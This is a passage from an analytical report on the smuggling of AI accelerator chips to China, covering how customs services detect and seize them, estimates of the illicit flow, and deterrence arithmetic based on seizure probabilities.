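Even when a risk score or a tip leads an officer to the right crate, the officer may not recognise that it holds a controlled AI chip, or may have no legal reason to keep the chip.

### What an X-ray image can show

Officers usually scan cargo before they open it. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016) explains why cargo images are harder to read than images of hand luggage. A 40-foot container has over a thousand times the volume of a cabin bag, and its contents overlap in the image. Scanners need high-energy X-rays to get through the steel and the load, which makes it harder to tell materials apart. Most systems also produce a flat image, because three-dimensional scanning is difficult at that scale.

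An AI server is large, and an image might show its fans, its power supplies and the eight big metal heat sinks over the accelerators. An operator could probably tell that a crate declared as cable adapters holds something else. But the operator couldn't tell an H100 from an H200, since they share the same processor design and differ mainly in memory. Telling a controlled card from a permitted one would be nearly as hard. Scanning can therefore expose a false description of the type of goods, but hardly ever a false model name.

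By 2016, researchers were training software to find cars, small metal weapons, and goods in containers declared as empty. They had few real X-ray images of contraband, so they made artificial ones. If a server lets 20% of the X-rays through and the boxes in front of it let 50% through, together they let 10% through. A program can therefore multiply an image of a server, pixel by pixel, into images of ordinary cargo and produce thousands of training examples. A customs service could do this for AI chips after scanning a few servers.

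Neural networks were new to the field in 2016 and are now the usual method. Customs services have been slower to adopt them, and CBP was still waiting for its image-sorting software in September 2025. Better software can't recover a detail that the scanner didn't record, such as the model of a chip under a heat sink.

### Part numbers and serial numbers

To identify the model, an officer normally has to open the box and read the label. The label gives a part number, which the officer can look up in the maker's catalogue, and a serial number, which identifies the individual unit. Manufacturers keep records of serial numbers for purposes such as warranty claims, so Nvidia or the server maker can usually confirm what it built and who first bought it. Later sales are harder to trace because each reseller has its own records and may not have noted the serial number.

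Checking the label works only if it is genuine. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* describes a December 2024 shipment of GPUs (graphics processing units, which include Nvidia's accelerators). The exporter, ALX Solutions, allegedly labelled the shipment falsely. The chips needed a licence for export to China. An officer who checked only that the boxes held GPUs would have found nothing wrong.

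Switching the hardware on would reveal a false model name, and would have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, but it requires the right equipment. A single card can run in a suitable workstation, but an eight-chip baseboard, the circuit board that holds a server's accelerators, needs a server built for it, and few customs posts are likely to have one. Removing a heat sink to read the markings on the chip could damage goods worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Rogers and colleagues note that officers have to inspect carefully because customs may owe compensation if the cargo is legitimate.

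### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* names three men. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Houston company called Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, have pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that a Houston judge delayed an Nvidia smuggling trial in June 2026, probably Gong and Yuan's.

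Hsu acted as a straw buyer, someone who buys goods for a hidden customer. According to The Wire China, he bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million and told its compliance staff that the user was American. The real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong, apparently without trouble.

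The next order was 300 baseboards for $55.6 million. Hsu told Lenovo they were for an AI company in Thailand, while a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global paid the deposit. In February 2025, BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the shipping information was wrong and misclassified the goods. It is unclear whether that error led agents to the shipment or they noticed it afterwards.

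The network then began to disguise the chips inside the United States. The best sources for this stage are sworn statements by two BIS agents. In *Criminal Complaint*, O'Neill (2025) alleges that Gong recruited workers through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". They covered Nvidia's trademark and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't seem to exist, and new labels on the boxes described the contents as an "adapter group". One false label discussed in the chat had a part number similar to Nvidia's, so an officer who searched for it might have found the real product.

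### How investigators found the chips

The breakthrough came from a tip. The Wire China notes that its original source is unknown. On 10 May 2025, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased a warehouse in New Jersey. They learned that 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. Two days later, a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent went to the warehouse and asked a worker why he was changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes".

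Agents removed the goods on 13 May. The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered $1 million for their return, on condition that their own people could check the boxes first. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, alleges that Yuan organized six inspectors, who opened every box on 27 May and compared the contents with photographs of the disguised boards. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls these "sham inspections" meant to mislead the authorities. Fox's account suggests instead that a buyer was genuinely checking that it would get the chips. The money arrived, and BIS agents openly detained the cargo when three lorries came for it the next morning.

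An informant at Yuan's company exposed a separate batch of 85 older A100 chips, which the informant's colleagues had agreed to store at the company's office in Virginia. Agents followed the pallet to a warehouse in New Jersey, where it had labels for "contactor controllers" and a packing slip for Germany. After the agents visited, the paperwork changed and the chips were booked on a flight towards Taiwan. On 10 June the agents opened all 26 boxes and found the A100s, worth about $663,000.

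There is no public evidence that a customs examination uncovered the network. The Department of Justice credits the investigation to BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The department does not mention CBP. A CBP officer may have helped find the Atlanta shipment, but the published accounts credit BIS.

Customs data helped once agents knew where to look. They found in CBP's export system that a New York shipping company had been filing exports of "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards" since 12 March. It declared that no licence was required, left the control number blank and gave an air freight facility near Toronto airport as the final destination. The named exporter's address in Colorado was a shared office where nobody had heard of that exporter.

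These warning signs had been in the system for two months. But many lawful exports also need no licence, and "adapter" is an ordinary word in the electronics trade. Even if the system had picked out one of these shipments, an officer would have found sealed boxes, tidy labels and circuit boards that roughly fitted the description.

The disguise seems to have worked well, judging by the list of detained goods. BIS identified 91 H200 baseboards, which hold 728 chips, along with A100 boards and servers. But Fox lists another 23 Nvidia baseboards as "unknown part and model due to label modifications". The agents were specialists who already knew they had Nvidia hardware, and they had more than six months between the detention and Fox's statement. They may not have tried switching the boards on, since they had plenty of other evidence. A customs officer with an aircraft waiting would have had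 far less time and information.

### Licence determinations and the power to hold cargo

In the United States, CBP officers and BIS agents can stop an export to check whether it is lawful. If they aren't sure, they ask the Commerce Department for a licence determination, a formal answer on whether the item needed a licence. CBP officers can send the request through HSI's Exodus Command Center, which passes such questions to the licensing agencies. Commerce staff work out the item's control number from its specifications, apply the rules in force on the date of export for the destination, buyer and use, and check whether a licence exists.

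A determination depends on what is known about the shipment. BIS could not assign a control number to one group of H200s in the New Jersey warehouse because it didn't know their specifications. The destination matters as much as the chip. When Hsu was buying, H100s needed a licence for Hong Kong but generally not for Taiwan or Thailand. An officer who correctly identified a crate of them on its way to a customer in Bangkok would probably have been told that no licence was required, unless there was evidence that the chips were going on to China. Under the November 2026 rule, the same shipment would usually need a licence.

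Knowingly submitting false export information is a crime in itself. Although calling a server an "adapter" makes it harder to recognise, the false description gives the officer a much stronger case once someone recognises the server.

American customs law generally gives officers 30 days to decide whether to admit detained imports. That limit doesn't appear to cover exports, so how long they are held depends largely on how quickly Commerce answers and whether agents find grounds to seize them. Seizure is the first step towards the government taking ownership of the goods. In the New Jersey case, BIS sent a detention notice on 3 June, six days after openly detaining the cargo. Fox's statement of 28 November still described the goods as detained, and agents had found no licence or application for them.

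A hold also forces the owner to explain the shipment. Fox quotes a planning document in which the group admitted that its Colorado front company "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS". The group considered building the company a simple website and noted that it would have to fill in missing contracts, orders and invoices. Yuan allegedly warned that the dates wouldn't fit. Asking for documents can expose a front company even when the goods look normal, though holds also delay honest exporters.

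Outside the United States, the officer needs grounds in local law. The table compares an American airport with two hubs on the route to China.

| What the officer finds | United States | Malaysia | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server leaving as "computer parts" | Can hold it for a false filing and request a licence determination | Can hold it for a false declaration or a missing permit | Can act on a false declaration under local law |
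| Correctly described server leaving without the required US licence | Can hold it | Can hold it if it has no Malaysian permit | Missing US licence is not a ground |
| Correct description, all required papers | Normally has to release it | Normally has to release it | Normally has to release it |

Under Malaysia's permit law, an officer need only show that a crate holds a high-performance American chip and has no permit, not that the server is going to China. The officer may still need help from the US government or Nvidia to identify the model. An American licence determination would be useful evidence but would not bind a Malaysian court.

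Hong Kong's licensing rules for strategic goods could give customs officers grounds to stop a correctly declared Blackwell server if it is on the local control list. Otherwise, American agents can ask for information or blacklist the consignee later, but they have no power to detain the shipment.

### A server with nothing visibly wrong

In a hypothetical case, a crate of H200 servers arrives in Kuala Lumpur in December 2026. The labels are genuine, the part numbers match the invoice and the US export licence is valid. The buyer is a data-centre company with a building, staff and enough electricity. A conscientious officer opens the crate, switches on one of the servers, finds the right serial number and releases the shipment. The servers are still diverted to China within a month.

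Any evidence of a plan to resell the servers was in messages, bank transfers or a side agreement, so the officer has made no mistake. Prosecutors describe a similar situation in a Los Angeles case. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the shipments left the United States with papers for Malaysia or Singapore that appeared valid, when neither destination required a licence. The new licensing rule lets BIS question such a buyer before the servers leave, but a buyer who can deceive Nvidia's compliance staff may also deceive a licensing officer.

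The officer in Kuala Lumpur can still help by recording the machines' serial numbers. If the machines return to the airport a few weeks later declared as "computer parts", a colleague who opens the crate can match them to the import. If they turn up in Shenzhen instead, investigators can use the numbers to trace the company that imported them, but the chips will already be in use.

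## What has been seized, compared with what got through

In 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport opened two falsely described shipments and found AI servers worth about $25 million. Whether that is a good result depends on how many shipments they had to open and how many chips went through unnoticed.

Interdiction yield is the amount that officers seize, measured against one of these two quantities:

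- Yield per examination = illicit shipments found ÷ shipments examined
- Interception rate = amount seized ÷ (amount seized + amount that got through)

A customs service can calculate its yield per examination from its own records, but calculating its interception rate also requires an estimate of what it missed. The invented figures in this table show how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

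| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit shipments | 200 | 1,000 |
| Examinations | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Illicit shipments found | 50 | 100 |
| Yield per examination | 1% | 2% |
| Interception rate | 25% | 10% |

Customs found twice as many illicit shipments in the second year, but 900 got through, compared with 150 the year before. If the agency published only its seizures, it would appear to have improved.

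### The Kuala Lumpur seizures

On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting cargo in Kuala Lumpur airport's free trade zone found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The servers had arrived by air, described as "computer components", and were due to be flown to another Asian country, which customs did not name. Customs valued them at 52.9 million ringgit, which The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) gives as about $13 million. Customs confiscated the servers and called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment.

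On 15 October, officers in the same zone found another 30 servers, worth 49.5 million ringgit (about $12 million). AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that customs suspected the same network as in the June shipment. Officials linked this syndicate to at least five cases, with seizures totalling more than 100 million ringgit. The June and October shipments alone were worth 102.4 million, so the other cases probably involved few chips, unless the total was well above 100 million.

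The October servers were worth about $400,000 each and the June ones about $180,000, so the later shipment probably contained newer chips. Neither announcement named a model. If every server held eight accelerators, customs seized 816 chips in all.

None of the press reports explains what led officers to the crates. It could have been a tip, a risk score or a routine check. By October, customs knew of at least one company involved in the June shipment, which may have helped. Officers at the airport were also opening computer equipment for other reasons. On 10 June they seized 4,760 vape cartridges hidden in computer casings, and the liquid turned out to contain methamphetamine. A search for drugs could therefore find AI chips by accident.

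Outside Malaysia, investigators made most of the known stops. American export control agents detained the chips in Operation Gatekeeper, mostly after a tip, and Taiwanese prosecutors say 56 servers in their case never left Taiwan. The processors that Chinese officers found at Gongbei were ordinary. No customs service appears to publish a regular count of the AI chips it seizes.

### How many chips reached China

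The most detailed estimate of the illicit flow is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a newer chip counts for more than one. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

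Epoch built two estimates and combined them. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. Epoch then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations, for chips that may never have reached China and for cases that nobody has discovered. In simplified form,

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the allegations ÷ share of diversion that came to light.

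Epoch assumes that between half and all of the alleged Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed, the blacklisted cloud company. Using the midpoints of these ranges, the total across all the cases is about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 80% for accuracy and dividing by 25% for detection gives about 610,000. Epoch's own simulation, which draws random values for each uncertain number, has a median of 530,000.

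The detection rate matters most in this calculation. The simplified result would be about 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate and about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch gives a range of 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a footnote. The medians are almost the same, so the inconsistency mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

The 25% is the share of diverted chips that ever came to light, not a seizure rate. It includes chips that reporters or prosecutors traced long after they arrived in China. As Epoch points out, catching a repeat offender once can reveal many earlier shipments. Epoch also excluded cases where it knew the diversion had failed, so a shipment that customs seized wouldn't appear in its database. The 25% is an informed guess, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

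The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It bases these ranges on press investigations, including one in which a *New York Times* reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them. Epoch then adds chips that Chinese companies obtained without a dealer. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Sellers may exaggerate their stock to attract buyers, which would make this estimate too high.

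Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS covered 2024, and ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended that work to 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
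| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Part of the difference comes from Epoch's assumption that smugglers moved more of the newer chips. In plain chip counts, the two-year totals are closer, at 378,000 and 466,000. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its count of sellers on the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

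### The chips that Nvidia could not find

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of allegations. No court has found that either scheme took place as alleged, although one defendant in the Super Micro case has pleaded guilty.

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia carried out an audit in late 2025 at the US government's request, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. It said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

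Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, the Megaspeed entry in Epoch's list should be close to zero, and the simplified calculation would give about 430,000 H100-equivalents instead of 610,000. Malaysian visits to data centres where Megaspeed's local arm rents space don't settle whether Nvidia is right either, because Teoh reports that the trade ministry described them as regular monitoring.

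Other evidence would raise the estimate. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, cites a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know the executive. If they are right, one person helped arrange shipments equal to about half of the 466,000 chips in Epoch's two-year estimate. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 chips Megaspeed itself bought.

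### Shipments that appear in trade records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual shipments. It found 50 exports of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one server. C4ADS also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

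AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used export records in a similar way. It identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, for two Chinese companies. Some of these shipments may be among the 50 that C4ADS found.

This method can only find chips that somebody named in a document. The C4ADS count would have missed the servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, because their papers listed them as components. C4ADS therefore says that its findings almost certainly understate the flow. The findings still show that some traders got restricted chips through customs even though they named the chips on export papers.

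### Comparing Malaysia's records with China's

When goods are traded between two countries, both usually record it. Researchers compare the two records, known as mirror trade data, to look for goods that one side missed. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, Juniewicz applied this method to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

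Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap because smugglers have more reason to lie to customs in Malaysia than in China. In Malaysia, an honest declaration might prompt officers to ask for a permit. In China, selling chips that the United States restricts is legal, so the importer has less reason to disguise them and may want proper papers for resale. The size of the gap is also plausible. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in Epoch's entry for the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips, a little over a fifth of Epoch's two-year estimate for all routes.

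But mirror data often disagree for innocent reasons. Import statistics normally record the country where the goods were made, while export statistics record the last known destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells it in Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.

Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. TrendForce (2025) cites a report that Super Micro's new plant in Johor, in southern Malaysia, could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. At an assumed $100,000 a rack, that would be worth $6 billion a year. The plant began shipping by the end of 2024, so the trade data cover about one year of its output. If half of that output went to China through distributors in other countries, it would account for nearly the whole gap. No public evidence shows that this happened, and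 Super Micro's customers are mostly outside China, but the trade data alone can't rule it out. Some of the servers could also have held the H20, which was legal to sell to China for much of the period.

Other differences are smaller or harder to measure. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which add little to the value of goods as expensive as servers. A shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January and be counted in the next year's imports. Malaysia may also classify a machine as computer parts while China classifies it as a server, with no intent to deceive.

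Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* describes a jump in computer exports from Taiwan to Malaysia in early 2025. The tariff codes don't show how many of these computers were AI servers. Some could have been bound for China, but lawful buyers may also have rushed to get servers before an American licensing rule planned for that May. The government withdrew the rule before it took effect.

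One test of the permit requirement Malaysia introduced in July 2025 is whether the gap between Malaysia's and China's records shrank afterwards. The combined totals for 2024 and 2025 can't show this, because most of that period came before the rule. Monthly figures could, but the rule might not fully explain even a clear fall. The American ban on the H20 between April and July 2025 changed demand for smuggled chips, and smugglers could have moved to another country. If the gap shrank in Malaysia while a similar one opened in Thailand, the rule would have changed the smuggling route more than the total amount smuggled.

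### Why 1.6% is not a seizure rate

The gap in the trade data averages $1.6 billion a year. The two Kuala Lumpur seizures, together worth $25 million, equal about 1.6% of that. This percentage is not enough to conclude that Malaysian customs stops one or two smuggled servers in a hundred.

The seizures took place in 2026, but the trade data cover 2024 and 2025, and smuggling may have grown or shrunk in between. The $25 million also covers only two of at least five cases that officials linked to the syndicate, and customs may have made other seizures without announcing them.

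The gap may overstate smuggling, because some of it probably has an innocent explanation, or understate it, because servers that the importer hid from Chinese customs or that went to Hong Kong first are missing from it. The two figures may also cover different goods, because the seized servers came from another Asian country and were only passing through Malaysia. If the importer had declared their origin correctly, China would not have counted them as Malaysian.

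The next table shows how much the result depends on the assumed flow. It treats the two seizures as a full year's total and adds them to the amount that got through.

| Assumed flow that got through | Value per year | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments that C4ADS traced | $4.5 million | 85% |
| A quarter of the trade gap | $400 million | 6% |
| The whole trade gap | $1.6 billion | 1.6% |
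| Epoch's estimate for 2025, all routes | $8.7 billion | 0.3% |

The last row uses Epoch's estimate of 280,000 chips, valued at $31,000 each. Its rate is too low for Malaysia, since many of those chips never went there. The first row's rate is far too high, because C4ADS could only count openly named chips. Malaysia's real rate is probably in the single digits or below, assuming at least a fair part of the trade gap is smuggling. If nearly all of the gap is innocent, customs could be catching a much larger share.

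The yield per examination is even less certain because Malaysian customs has not published how many crates its officers opened in the free trade zone. Two finds in 20 examinations would suggest excellent intelligence, but luck might produce about as many in 20,000.

### Seizure rates for drugs

Drug agencies have dealt with the same problem for decades. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimates cocaine production by measuring coca fields in satellite images and multiplying the area by the likely yield. By estimates of this kind, authorities worldwide seized around 40% of cocaine and 20% of opiates in the late 2000s. These rates cover every seizure between the laboratory and the street, so the chance of a seizure at any one border was much lower. The rates may also be too high, because traffickers dilute drugs along the way and a seized kilogram may contain less than a kilogram of pure cocaine.

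The US Coast Guard measures a single stage of the journey. In fiscal 2017 it stopped about 8% of the cocaine that US agencies believed was heading to the United States on non-commercial vessels. This figure is closer to what a customs service would want to know about chips, although the Coast Guard uses ships and aircraft to look for smugglers' boats, while an airport officer has to find a crate among lawful cargo.

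Governments could estimate the total number of smuggled chips more accurately than the total amount of smuggled cocaine, because Nvidia knows how many chips it sells, while nobody registers coca harvests. It is harder to find out where the chips went. An audit like the one at Megaspeed puts an upper limit on how many chips a company could have diverted, if the inspectors check serial numbers and don't count the same machine twice.

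### Measuring what customs misses

Random examinations can also replace some of the guesswork about how many shipments are illicit. In the earlier example, officers who examined 200 of 5,000 server shipments at random would find about eight illicit ones, which suggests about 200 among all 5,000. If targeting catches 40 in the same year, its interception rate is about 20%.

Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, running from about 87 to 387 illicit shipments. That puts the interception rate between 10% and 46%. This range is still narrower than the one in the table above, and it comes from 200 examinations. But the estimate would leave out accurately declared servers with a dishonest buyer.

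The agency can avoid the problem of rarity by running covert tests, in which it sends disguised servers through customs. If officers stop two of 20, the estimated interception rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. With ten stops in 100 tests, the interval narrows to about 5% to 18%. Non-working copies like the dummies in the Super Micro case would be much cheaper than real servers and could look the same on an X-ray.

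Such tests have exposed failures at other agencies. In 2015, a leak revealed that undercover testers had carried banned items through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2005, GAO investigators drove radioactive material into the United States from both Canada and Mexico. The radiation detectors worked and officers questioned the drivers, but forged documents persuaded the officers to let them through. A test with AI servers could show whether a shipment got through because nobody flagged it or because an officer opened the crate and believed the label.

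Serial numbers could help check Epoch's assumed detection rate. If investigators recorded the serial numbers of 100 smuggled chips on sale in China, and Nvidia traced 25 of them to buyers already named in indictments or news reports, that would suggest a detection rate of about 25%. The sample would have to represent the whole market, which is hard when sellers remove labels and the largest buyers don't use public marketplaces.

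## Detection probability and when it deters

An interception rate summarizes a whole year of smuggling, but a smuggler sending one crate cares about the detection probability, the chance that officers stop that crate.

### From selection to seizure

Customs stops an illicit shipment only if officers select it for opening, recognise what is inside and have legal grounds to hold it. The detection probability is therefore

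*p* = *s* × *r* × *h*

where *s* is the chance that officers open the crate, *r* is the chance that they recognise the chips once it is open, and *h* is the chance that they can lawfully hold chips they have recognised. With illustrative values of 5%, 50% and 80%, *p* is 2%. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | *p* |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Selection doubles to 10% | 4% |
| Recognition rises to 100% | 4% |
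| Lawful hold rises to 100% | 2.5% |
| Selection rises to 100% | 40% |
| Officers have no power to hold | 0% |

The selection rate has by far the most room to rise. Even if officers recognised and could hold every chip, *p* would only reach 5%. But no busy airport can open everything, and training officers to recognise a server is probably cheaper than opening twice as many crates. The legal power to hold chips matters most where officers lack it, because good targeting and training achieve nothing without it.

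No customs service has published any of these three probabilities for AI chips. The closest evidence on selection is the inspection rates for other cargo, and a crate that looks routine is much less likely than average to be inspected. There is less evidence on recognition. In Operation Gatekeeper, specialist agents knew that 23 relabelled boards were Nvidia's but could not name the model. The chance of a lawful hold can be estimated from the law. It is probably high for a falsely declared server in Malaysia, but may be close to zero in Hong Kong for a correctly declared server that lacks only an American licence.

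Whether officers recognise the chips also depends on why they opened the crate. Suppose they open 4% of illicit crates on routine suspicion and recognise the chips in 40% of those, and open another 1% because of a tip and recognise the chips in 90% of those. They still recognise the chips in half of the illicit crates they open, but tips account for a fifth of the openings and 36% of the seizures.

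### Fifty shipments at 2%

Smugglers rarely send just one crate. If each shipment has the same independent chance *p* of being stopped, the chance of losing at least one out of *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Shipments at *p* = 2% | Chance of at least one loss | Expected losses | Expected share that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 | 98% |
| 50 | 64% | 1 | 98% |
| 100 | 87% | 2 | 98% |
| 200 | 98% | 4 | 98% |

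Customs can be fairly good at exposing diversion networks while stopping very little of their cargo. A network that sends 50 shipments will probably lose one, and the seizure may give investigators a company name, a forwarder and a set of serial numbers, but the buyers in China can still expect to receive the other 49.

The same arithmetic works for checks after delivery. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed a registry of exported chips, from which BIS would pick some at random and require the owners to produce them. If 10,000 chips out of a million had gone missing, 229 checks would give a 90% chance of picking at least one of them:

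ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 10,000/1,000,000) ≈ 229.

On average, those checks would find two or three of the 10,000 missing chips. That is enough to start an investigation, but the rest would still be in China.

The 64% figure depends heavily on shipments being stopped independently of one another. Suppose instead that customs has a tip about one network in fifty, stops everything that network sends, and stops no other shipments. The average *p* is still 2%, but a network that sends 50 shipments has only a 2% chance of losing any.

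A seizure can also affect later shipments, because officers who find one crate can flag everything from the same firm or forwarder. The table shows the average result for a network that plans 50 shipments and starts with *p* at 2%.

| After the first seizure | Shipments that arrive, on average |
|---|---|
| The network switches to a new company, and *p* stays at 2% | 49 |
| The network keeps its company, and *p* rises to 50% | 40 |
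| The network gives up | 31 |

Most of the benefit of a seizure can therefore come from shipments that officers never handle. How long that benefit lasts depends on how quickly the smugglers can replace a company. Malaysian customs suspected the same network was behind both of its 2026 airport seizures, so losing 72 servers in June apparently didn't stop the network.

### The break-even probability

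Suppose a smuggler buys a shipment for *c* and can sell it in China for *v*. If officers stop it, the smuggler loses the goods and pays a further penalty *F*. The expected profit is

(1 − *p*)*v* − *c* − *pF*.

A risk-neutral smuggler, who cares only about the average result, stops when this falls below zero. Rearranging gives the break-even probability:

*p* > (*v* − *c*) ÷ (*v* + *F*).

Epoch AI suggests that chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged.

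| Resale price | No further penalty | Penalty of 2*c* | Penalty of 10*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5*c* | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| 2*c* | 50% | 25% | 8% |

Margins vary between cases. One broker on Epoch's list allegedly sold chips for $230 million that would have cost $180 million from the maker, and another reportedly sold about $50 million worth for $103 million. Without a further penalty, their break-even probabilities of detection would be 22% and 51%.

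All of these are well above 2%. If smugglers can double their money and risk only the cargo, even opening every crate in the example above would not deter them, because *p* would be 40% and the break-even probability is 50%. At *p* = 2%, the penalty would have to be 23.5 times the cost of the cargo at the lower resale price and 48 times at the higher one, or $23.5 million to $48 million for a shipment that cost $1 million.

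Seizures too rare to deter smugglers still raise their costs. If officers seize 2% of shipments, a smuggler needs to charge about 2% more to cover the losses; if they seize 10%, about 11% more. The Cross-border Research Association's *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect*, a review of research on deterrence at ports, notes that criminal businesses that are run like legal ones very likely budget for seizures. If enough smugglers give up, the resale price in China will probably rise, which raises the probability of seizure at which the remaining smugglers break even.

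The calculation also changes once the smuggler has bought the servers, because the purchase price is spent and the choice is now between sending them to China and selling them locally. If they would fetch only 0.8*c* in Malaysia and 2*c* in China, the break-even probability of detection without a penalty rises from 50% to 60%. The risk of detection therefore deters smugglers more effectively before the purchase than at the airport.

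### Who bears the loss

The formula treats the smuggler as one person who pays for the goods, collects the profit and takes the punishment. Real networks divide these roles. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Hong Kong logistics company paid the deposit on the large order that Hsu placed in Houston. A straw buyer who spends other people's money loses little when officers seize the goods, but may go to prison.

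The break-even probability is *g* ÷ (*g* + *F*) for someone who earns a fee *g* on each successful shipment and has none of their own money in the cargo. If the fee is $100,000 and the person would pay $1 million to avoid the punishment, the probability is 9%. A network may therefore find it harder to recruit people within reach of American courts than to finance the chips. The financier, who may be in China, risks little beyond the money.

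Risk aversion lowers the chance of seizure needed to deter small traders. Suppose a trader with $1.2 million spends $1 million on servers that can be sold for $2 million. A risk-neutral trader would accept up to a 50% chance of seizure. If the trader values each doubling of wealth equally, a common way to model risk aversion, the threshold is about 25%, because a seizure would leave only $200,000. A large organisation that spreads its money over hundreds of shipments behaves more like the risk-neutral trader.

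Prison is the strongest penalty for people the police can reach, and it doesn't depend on a seizure at the border. Let *d* be the chance that a smuggler is eventually punished for a shipment, whether or not it arrived. The expected profit is then

(1 − *p*)*v* − *c* − *dF*.

If the chance of being caught at the border (*p*) is 2% and the cargo resells for twice its cost (2*c*), a 25% chance of later punishment (*d*) would deter smuggling with a penalty just under four times the cargo's cost, instead of the 48 times needed with border checks alone. The 25% comes from Epoch's assumption about the share of diverted chips that comes to light. The chance of punishment must be lower, since investigators can trace a chip without being able to arrest anyone for moving it. The comparison still suggests that later investigations could deter more than border checks, at least for people who live or travel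 where the US can have them arrested.

Punishment deters less when it is delayed. Prosecutors date the busiest shipments in the Super Micro case to spring 2025, and Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027. If smugglers discount the future by 20% a year, a punishment three years away counts for 58% as much as an immediate one. With a resale price of 2*c* and a penalty of 2*c*, this raises the break-even probability from 25% to 32%.

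### Why customs should be partly unpredictable

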